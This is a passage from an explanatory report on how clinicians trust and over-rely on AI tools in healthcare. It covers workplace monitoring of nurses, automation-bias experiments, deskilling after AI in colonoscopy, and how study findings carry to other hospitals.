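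In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former advice-line nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health organisation, said managers routinely criticised people who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, or summoned them to performance meetings. Call length counted towards the nurses' monthly scores, and software made daily predictions about whether they were being unproductive. Seven accounts are too few to show how widespread this is. But if their description is right, a nurse who thinks a caller needs another ten minutes has to weigh the caller's safety against her score.

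Nurses' unions object to the loss of privacy, but National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* also warns that AI could erode nurses' skills. It adds that a model's errors could put nurses' licences at risk if hospitals and software companies refuse to accept liability. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies.

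Required use can also remove a check that staff relied on. In ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*, a nurse named Breslin describes an automated report that replaced the conversation between nurses when a patient moved from the emergency department to another unit. He once walked into a patient's room without a mask because nothing had alerted him that the patient had COVID-19. He could have asked the other nurse about this if they had spoken. One case doesn't establish that automated reports are worse overall, since tired nurses also forget to mention things, but without the conversation, nurses lose one way to catch the report's mistakes.

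Managers have reasonable arguments for standardising how staff use AI tools and for some monitoring. If each nurse decides whether to look at a deterioration alert, a patient's safety depends on who is on duty. The hospital also can't tell whether a tool works if half the staff ignore it. Healthcare IT News' *Nurses have a deep distrust of AI* describes a Kaiser programme that analyses hospital patients' records every hour and sends warnings to a specialised team of nurses, who decide how urgently bedside staff need to act. The programme covers 21 hospitals and reportedly saves about 500 lives a year. A system like this would do much less good if staff could opt out whenever they were busy.

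Limits on call length are meant to let nurses answer more callers. In eight hours, a nurse can take 32 calls of 15 minutes but only 24 of 20 minutes, and the eight people who don't get through may include someone with chest pain. Average call length could show managers where they need more staff. Penalising a nurse for one long call is harder to defend, because the nurse may have had a good medical reason for it.

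Records of how staff use a tool can also make care safer. Chupetlovska and colleagues suggest regular audits of AI-assisted decisions, which could reveal that a department has stopped checking a tool's output. The Kenyan clinics described earlier used their records to coach clinicians, who then left fewer serious alerts unresolved. But if nurses expect managers to use the same records against them, they have an incentive to click through alerts quickly and keep quiet about mistakes.

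A critic and a hospital association in Michigan disagree about what hospitals use AI for. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, the critic, Brown, says hospitals use the data they collect to make unreasonable decisions about care and staffing, apparently to lower labour costs. The Michigan Health & Hospital Association rejects the description of AI as a monitoring tool and says its members' main aim is to improve patients' outcomes. Both could be partly right, because a system bought for patient safety can still produce data about staff.

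A written agreement could narrow the dispute by specifying what data the hospital collects, who sees it, and whether managers may use it in disciplinary cases. Some unions have bargained for a right to know when hospitals introduce AI, and nurses at 17 hospitals run by the US company HCA Healthcare have won protections. But Brown says hospitals don't always follow such rules.

### When staff accept a tool under pressure

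Many nurses work with AI tools they did not choose. In the 2026 State of Nursing Survey, reported in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 40% of nurses said they had no meaningful say in which tools their workplace used, and only 19% believed nurses had a real say. In the same survey, 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39% were unsure.

Doctors may not realise how left out nurses feel. *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption* (Becker's ASC Review) reports that 41% of the nurses in Elsevier's 2026 survey said decisions about AI rarely or never reflected their views. Only 19% of physicians thought nurses' views went unheard. A hospital that asks its senior doctors whether staff support a new tool could therefore get an overly optimistic answer.

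Some of this distrust is directed at employers rather than software. In early 2024, National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members and other registered nurses. Sixty per cent said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union campaigns against many uses of AI, and nurses who share its concerns were probably more likely to answer. A union official plausibly attributed the result to the pandemic, when hospitals were short of staff and supplies and nurses lost trust in their employers. Better evidence of a tool's accuracy would do little to reassure nurses who doubt their employer's motives for buying it.

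Such a nurse may still use the tool because her manager requires it, her colleagues expect it, or she worries about how a lawyer would view a dismissed alert. In the survey of remote radiologists described earlier, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only 19 recommended that their employer keep the tool. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a mark that a radiologist dismissed could appear in a lawsuit years later.

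Fear of blame can lead staff to rely heavily on a tool they don't trust. On ward B in the earlier example, 16 of the tool's 114 alerts were correct. If doctors ordered tests after every alert to protect themselves, 98 patients would have tests they didn't need, and the hospital's logs would look the same as if the doctors trusted the tool.

A hospital that wants to know what its staff really think of a tool could let them disagree with it without penalty, ask them to record why, and survey them anonymously. It could also make the tool optional on a few wards for a month. If use fell from 95% of eligible patients to 40%, much of the earlier use was due to the requirement. The hospital would still have to ask staff why they stopped, because some may have trusted the tool but found it too slow.

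## When reliance does not match a tool's accuracy

If a hospital persuades its staff to trust a tool more, they will probably follow more of its outputs. This benefits patients only if those extra outputs are mostly right. Nurses who act on more sepsis alerts will get some patients treated sooner, but will also send more patients without sepsis for blood tests.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

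As a measured rate, over-reliance is the share of a tool's wrong outputs that clinicians follow. Under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that they reject:

over-reliance = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician responds to it as follows:

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
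|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All outputs | 84 | 16 | 100 |

She rejects 8 of the tool's 80 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of 10%, and follows 12 of its 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 60%. She agrees with the tool in 84% of cases, which is close to its 80% accuracy even though she follows more than half of its mistakes.

Suppose she also corrects every wrong output she rejects, and makes an error every time she rejects a right one. Her final decisions are then right in 72 + 8 = 80 cases, no better than the tool alone. She has prevented eight errors and introduced eight others. If p is the tool's accuracy, U is under-reliance and O is over-reliance, the general formula is:

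final accuracy = p × (1 − U) + (1 − p) × (1 − O)

More trust would not necessarily help this clinician. If she followed 78 of the right outputs and 18 of the wrong ones, her agreement with the tool would rise to 96%, but her accuracy would stay at 80%. If she followed the same 72 right outputs and only 6 wrong ones, her agreement would fall to 78% and her accuracy would rise to 86%. A manager who judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it would prefer the first change.

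The formula gives too favorable a result, because a clinician who rejects a wrong output may replace it with a different wrong answer. It also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. They often measure it in clinicians by planting mistakes in a tool's advice and counting how many follow the incorrect advice.

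In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assign a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 mammograms, to make the product credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

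The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Across the 12 wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists averaged about two correct ratings each, and the very experienced ones five or six.

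The experiment used no real AI, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so it measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from software. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which is more than most hospitals would accept. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been hard to rate anyway.

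In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of brain arteries both with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Difficult images cannot explain the change because the same readers saw the same scans, but there were only a few readers at each level.

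Experiments can also make automation bias look rare by reporting it as a share of all assessments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched sides to agree with it 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 correct judgements. Those 38 new errors were about 7% of all assessments but more than half of the switches.

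The paper reports automation bias, in which an expert abandons a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion, in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). But in most of those assessments, this could not have happened. If it was possible in 150 of them, for example, the rate among those would be about 25%. The 7% rate stayed about the same under time pressure, though the experts' estimates were less accurate when they were rushed.

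### Wrong advice from language models

The largest effect of experience in a recent study appears in an experiment with radiology residents, who are doctors training to be radiologists. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written reports on 15 fictional breast patients. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written the cases and two radiologists had checked them. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version.

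Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For patients with cancer, they chose correctly in 23 of 25 cases with a sensible estimate and 12 of 25 with a wrong one. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of all cases, respectively.

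The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The senior group's median rating was 5 for sensible estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior group's medians were 4 and 3. The senior residents' trust therefore had much better resolution, in Lee and See's sense. Because each group had only ten people and the findings were already described in words, the experiment is weak evidence of how well senior residents would resist a wrong mark on an actual image. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were much worse at resisting errors than these senior residents.

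Clinicians sometimes reach the same wrong answer as an AI on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen set of consultations, a language-model assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, the assistant ran but the doctors could not see its output.

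When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% of the time if not. Counting every match as over-reliance would therefore overstate the problem, since only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to seeing the suggestion. Even that difference could be chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 5.19. The doctors did better overall with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among the three or fewer they submitted in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

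A fairer count includes only cases in which the clinician and the tool disagree at first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this count in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers of a language model called CORA and the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. None of CORA's mistakes were planted.

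The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Counted this way, over-reliance and under-reliance were both about 35%.

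The result depended heavily on whether a physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had some reason to pay attention to the sources, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians thought the sources supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. But they had little protection when a wrong answer came with a convincing source. The last row covers only 48 decisions, and support was not assigned at random, so a physician already tempted by a wrong answer may have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

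Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a physician could still accept an occasional wrong diagnosis without changing the general pattern of the notes.

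### Physicians' trust in agentic models

An agentic model can use other software while answering a question, for example to search for a guideline, calculate a score or enlarge part of an image. Users can often see these steps, which might give them better grounds for trust. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*. Three US physicians reviewed answers to 315 cases that included medical images, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

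In one case, a young woman with asthma had a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard drug. When it had tools, it searched for guidance on asthma, found that adenosine could dangerously narrow the airways, and instead recommended verapamil, the reference answer.

The physicians judged the agentic model's reasoning trustworthy in 265 cases (84%). The most common reason, in 119 of these, was that it cited literature or guidelines. They also ranked its final answer against those of o3 without tools and an older model, GPT-4o, according to which they would be most willing to adopt. Yan and colleagues counted a first place as trust and a second or third place as distrust:

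| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 205 | 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (24%) | 67 (27%) |
| Right answers | 110 | 70 |
| Right answers not ranked first | 5 (5%) | 37 (53%) |

Yan and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong answers that users trusted and under-reliance as the share of right answers that they distrusted, which fits the definitions of the two terms. Some studies instead divide these errors by the number of trusted and distrusted answers. This gives a different measure, which is useful for finding out how often a trusted answer is wrong. For example, physicians ranked o3 with tools first in 154 cases, and 49 of those answers (32%) were wrong.

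The numerators are the weak point because the physician had to rank one of the three answers first in every case. If all three were wrong, the physician still had to "trust" one, and if two were right, the physician had to "distrust" at least one of them. Many of the 37 right answers from o3 without tools may have come second only because the version with tools was also right, so the 53% shouldn't count as under-reliance in the ordinary sense.

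Yan and colleagues conclude that the agentic model reduced errors of trust overall. The two kinds of error together fell from 104 to 54, but that inflated figure accounts for 32 of the 50 fewer errors. The other 18 are wrong answers ranked first, which became less common partly because the agentic model gave fewer wrong answers. The difference in over-reliance, 24% against 27%, could easily be chance. The physicians clearly preferred the agentic model, and it was right more often (35% of cases against 22%), but the study offers little evidence that they were better at spotting its mistakes.

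The experiment dates from June 2025, and newer models are much more capable. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because it showed its steps in detail, which its successors did not. They also measured the physicians' willingness to adopt an answer but did not ask them to solve the cases themselves.

### How a good record can weaken checking

A tool that is rarely wrong gives its users little practice in catching errors. Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check each output. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, she will find an error every 20 minutes of checking on average, but if it is wrong 1% of the time, finding one will take more than three hours. After months of finding nothing, she may reasonably check less, and a long run of successes will keep her trust high, as in the trust-updating model described earlier.

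Staff can over-rely more on one tool than another and still do less harm with it, if it makes fewer errors. If the nurse follows half of the first tool's 100 errors and 90% of the second tool's 10, 50 errors get through with the first tool and 9 with the second. The danger is that a very good tool may get worse, perhaps because the hospital buys a new scanner. If the second tool's error rate rises to 10%, it will make 100 errors, and 90 will get through if she still follows 90% of them.

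Physicians may not notice when an AI tool becomes less reliable. In the experiment described in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked through four blocks of cases with an AI whose reliability fell as they went on. Afterwards, only 6 (12.5%) reported the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

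The physicians' average trust fell slightly, from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last. But half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and their confidence in those answers also fell, although the answers were no worse than before. Perhaps some of them sensed that something was wrong and blamed themselves.

None of these experiments proves that a tool's good record causes over-reliance. The radiologists in the mammography study saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one, but the study had no comparison group that saw a wrong suggestion at the start. The explanation is plausible, and a trial that varied only the tool's early record could test it.

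### Detection rates after AI in colonoscopy

Clinicians who stop practising a task could also become worse at it, which some researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others.

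The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

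The study compared two periods rather than running a randomised trial, and the use of AI was not the only difference between them. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. If those patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed, detection would fall even if the doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether they had rushed.

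Two other results are reasons for caution. In the second period, colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, no better than the rate without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had declined. But the rate may simply have been low because there were fewer adenomas to find. The biggest drop, 12.1 percentage points, was at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance.

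The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in the two periods. This is somewhat reassuring for patients, but these growths were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

The journal published several replies. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as examining hidden folds of the bowel. In their view, this is harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and practising regularly with the AI turned off.

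In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when AI was on, as if the doctors were waiting for its marks. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

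A prospective study from Norway, with Mori as one of its authors, has since found no such loss. For Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

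| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was the temporary improvement among less experienced doctors. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it (confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used different AI systems and counted different growths.

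Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in study design that could explain why the Polish and Norwegian results conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who are used to AI might search less carefully on a day without it, then recover once it is gone for good. In that case, the problem would be reduced attention rather than lost skill, and hospitals that alternate between working with and without AI would have the most reason to worry.

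Studies of longer use are mildly encouraging but weak. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that their detection rate without it did not fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results later among doctors who had trained with AI, but only six doctors took part. On this evidence, a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is possible but unproven.

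### Do confidence displays help?

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that he wanted to find ways of presenting AI output that encourage users to assess it critically. One option is to show a confidence score, which is more useful the better it distinguishes the tool's mistakes from its correct results.

If the tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases reports low confidence in 25 of them, a clinician can follow the other 75 outputs and decide those 25 cases herself. In this example, she gets 18 of the 25 right. If the low-confidence group contains 15 of the tool's 20 mistakes, 70 of the 75 outputs she follows are right, and her final accuracy is 88%. If the confidence scores are no better than random, the group contains only 5 mistakes, and her accuracy is 78%, which is worse than following the tool every time.

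A tool's scores may be informative and still not change how people use it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a study of autism diagnosis, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not track the software's accuracy. The developers plan to show the software's certainty beside its suggestions but have not yet reported whether this helps.

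Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that, in earlier experiments, the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than a system's stated accuracy or confidence. In Wang's experiment, described earlier, a record of similar past cases helped more than overall accuracy. Together, these findings suggest that giving staff only a percentage does little to match their reliance to a tool's accuracy.

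### Does deciding first help?

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Ventura and colleagues cite an experiment in which requiring an initial answer reduced over-reliance, but the results with physicians are less encouraging.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of difficult cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Both groups outperformed physicians with ordinary reference sources, who scored 75%.

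The trial was a poor test of whether deciding first protects physicians against wrong advice, because the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. When a tool is nearly always right, anything that makes people keep their own answers can lower their score. Testing for that protection would require cases with errors deliberately added to the AI's advice.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's analysis tended to overlap with what the doctor had written, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. A doctor who takes such an analysis as independent confirmation may become more certain of a mistake. Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI give its opinion before it receives the doctor's.

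In the experiment where the AI became less reliable, deciding first did not help physicians notice the decline. Eight of the 24 who decided first reported it when asked, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the AI's answer first. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all decided first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Deciding first may reduce over-reliance, but it does not prevent it.

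### Can people learn when to doubt a tool?

Some evidence supports teaching people about a tool's known failures, though it comes from a study of the general public. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin marks. Everyone saw a risk score, a reliability score and a heat map. The researchers gave five groups different introductions, some with examples of good or bad predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

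Only this last introduction reliably improved how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the effect was modest. The set of 15 cases people happened to see explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Clinicians might benefit more, because they can connect a known weakness to the patient in front of them, or less, because they have less time to think about it.

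Medical schools are beginning to teach this kind of caution. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year students a lecture on AI's limitations and practice with a chatbot. It reports that little research has evaluated automation bias at that stage of training. Training in the clinical task may matter as much as training about AI. The senior residents in the breast imaging experiment resisted bad advice far better than the juniors, though they also differed in age and general experience.

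Feedback on outcomes should help clinicians learn which outputs to doubt, but its effect on over-reliance remains largely unmeasured. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but the participants never learned the true diagnoses. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, described earlier, saw the correct answer after every case and still followed more wrong advice when their trust was high. That experiment had no group without feedback, so the doctors might have done even worse without it.

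A hospital could measure over-reliance with old cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose staff see 50 of the tool's past mistakes, mixed with a larger number of correct outputs, and follow 20 of the mistakes. Their over-reliance is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. If they followed 12 of 50 new mistakes after a few months of feedback, the improvement could still be due to chance. A fall to 10 would be harder to attribute to chance. The hospital would also have to count the correct outputs that staff rejected, because people who have just seen many of a tool's failures might stop following it at all, which would reduce their over-reliance to zero.

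## How far findings carry to other settings and sectors

A hospital that has not tested its own staff has to rely on findings from elsewhere. Suppose a study in one emergency department finds that nurses trust a sepsis tool more when its alerts give reasons. A manager could use the study to predict how nurses will respond to the same tool in another hospital, to a different company's sepsis tool, or to software that plans staff rotas. People often treat these predictions as one, but each needs its own evidence.

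| Claim | What changes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding holds for the same tool at another site | Patients, equipment, staff, workload and rules | A test of accuracy on the new site's patients, and records of what its staff do with the output |
| It holds for another tool in the same specialty | The tool's errors, its screen and often its exact task | Studies of several tools in that specialty, ideally with the same staff |
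| It holds in another specialty or sector | Training, the cost of an error, and who answers for it | The same measurements in several fields |

A finding about a tool may not hold at another site, even when the software is identical. If the condition is rarer there, the share of correct alerts can fall, as it did from 67% to 14% in the earlier example of two wards, so the Jordanian clinicians had good reason to want proof from their own hospital. Testing accuracy at the new site is also not enough, because the first hospital may have trained its nurses for weeks or set a stricter alert threshold, and their trust may depend on that as much as on the software.

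The number of tools in a study matters more than the number of clinicians when applying its findings to other tools. Suppose 1,000 radiologists give one tool an average trust rating of 4.2 out of 5. That average is very precise, but it describes a single tool, and the next three might get 2.9, 3.5 and 4.0. A study of 50 radiologists who each used all four would be much better evidence of how radiologists respond to AI in general. The task matters too, since the gastroenterologists described earlier were more willing to trust AI to find a polyp than to guide a needle.

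Trust is hard to compare across specialties. If nurses trust a deterioration alert less than radiologists trust an image reader, the profession, the task or the tool could be responsible. Researchers could narrow this down by showing both groups the same tool and the same cases. They could also test whether a mechanism carries over, since a result such as a 0.8-point fall in trust is tied to one questionnaire. For example, they could test whether staff in a pharmacy or a control room also lose trust when false alarms take a long time to check.

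### Predicting an effect for a different group of staff

An average effect found in one hospital may not hold in another if the mix of staff differs, even when the tool is the same and each type of staff responds to it in the same way. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of a tool's advice by 10 percentage points among novices and not at all among experts. The average effect is 8 points in a hospital where 80% of staff are novices, but only 2 points where 20% are. If the second hospital relied on the first one's average, it would expect four times the increase it would actually get.

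If a study reports results for each subgroup, another hospital can weight them by its own staff:

expected effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + …

The same calculation can be applied to real results from the breast imaging experiment with radiology residents. A wrong AI estimate lowered the share of correct decisions by 32 percentage points among juniors and by 1.4 among seniors. On cases where the AI is badly wrong, the expected drop would be about 26 points in a department with 80% juniors and about 7.5 points in one with 20% juniors.

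Weighting works only if each subgroup responds in the new setting as it did in the old one. In the mammography experiment, which used images rather than written descriptions, the very experienced radiologists did 37 points worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Anyone predicting this from the senior residents' results would have expected almost no gap.

The prediction can also be wrong if the gain depends on a second characteristic, such as workload. Suppose the novices' average gain of 10 points came from a gain of 14 points on quiet wards, where two thirds of them worked, and 2 points on busy ones. A new hospital with 80% novices, all on busy wards, would gain 1.6 points instead of the predicted 8. Predicting this correctly would require results for each combination of experience and workload, and few studies of clinicians are large enough to provide them.

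When a tool is optional, the people who use it are not representative of the staff. If novices make up 80% of the workforce but only half of them open the tool, while all the experts do, novices make up 67% of users and the expected effect drops from 8 points to 6.7. Weighting also can't account for people the original study left out, such as night staff, because the study has no estimate of the effect on them.

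Predictions based on small subgroups are also imprecise. If the novices' gain of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 18, the prediction for the group with 80% novices ranges from about 1.6 to 14.4 points, even if the experts' effect is known to be zero.

### What 18 experts agreed on

Starke and colleagues tried to identify what trust in very different kinds of healthcare AI has in common, rather than measure effects. Eighteen experts met for three days in Lausanne, Switzerland, in September 2022 and agreed on five examples and a framework for describing them. Smaller groups then wrote up one example each, and the panel compared the results and commented in writing until everyone approved the text.

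The framework has five parts. The environment is the setting the tool is intended for. The actors are the people and organisations in the trust relationship. The frame is the history, culture, fears and public debate that shape how people see the tool. The causes are what make the tool trustworthy, and the effects are what trust leads to. For the nurse with the sepsis alert, the environment is a surgical ward at night, and the actors include the doctor she pages and the company that built the tool. The frame might include her memories of an older alert that was usually wrong.

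| Example | Who has to trust it | What frames their trust | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself | Mainly medical staff | Fear that AI will replace radiologists | Accuracy, transparent design, human skill |
| A warning of circulatory failure in intensive care | Doctors and nurses | Stress, time pressure, alert fatigue | Accuracy, explanations, fairness, rigorous testing |
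| EPIWATCH, a public website that tracks disease outbreaks | Health officials, policy makers, the public | The severity of the outbreak, conspiracy theories | Past accuracy, endorsement by authorities |
| A robotic hand brace controlled by brain signals | Stroke patients and those who care for them | Science fiction, attitudes to robots | Accuracy, privacy, long-term technical support |
| Software that directs extra care to patients across US hospitals | Health systems, clinicians, patients | News reports about algorithms | Reliability, accuracy, transparency |

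The experts agreed most on the causes and effects of trust. In all five examples, accuracy supported trust, and trust led to acceptance and use. They also thought that developers of any tool should be open about their design choices and the values behind them. They settled on a minimal definition of trust, much like Nickel's, as giving an AI system discretion over a specific healthcare task.

The examples differed in how they were framed, how much users already knew, and how risks balanced against benefits. A radiologist and a stroke patient need different information about how a device works. A mistake in intensive care can kill one patient, while one in allocating care can disadvantage a whole population.

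The allocation software shows how much a shared factor such as accuracy can hide. US hospitals used the software, made by Optum, in managing the care of more than 200 million people. It predicted patients' costs and used them as a measure of need. It therefore gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients, although race was not an input. A manager who checked the cost predictions might have found them accurate and still have been wrong to trust the software to find the sickest patients.

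The panel reached its conclusions through discussion and did not measure any user's trust. Sixteen of the 18 experts listed Europe as a location. The most common backgrounds were philosophy (eight people) and computer science (six). Four had a background in medicine, but the panel included no nurses, hospital administrators or patients. Critics who think "trust" is the wrong word were poorly represented, because the organisers recruited people who already worked on trust in AI. Most of the examples concern a tool's first adoption, and none is a language-model adviser, because the workshop took place two months before ChatGPT appeared.

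For those reasons, the framework is more useful for comparing two settings than for predicting trust in either. A manager can fill in its five parts for the hospital in a study and for her own, and may notice, for example, that the study's staff chose their tool while hers had it imposed on them. Starke and colleagues consider it only a first approximation to speak of trust in medical AI in general.

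### One chest X-ray tool at seven clinics

Even within radiology, staff at different sites can want different things from the same software. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes 19 sessions with 13 radiologists at five sites in Kenya and two in Denmark. The researchers showed them successive versions of an AI tool for chest X-rays, which could move urgent cases up the list and mark possible abnormalities. Radiologists began their answers with "it depends" when asked which findings the tool should detect.

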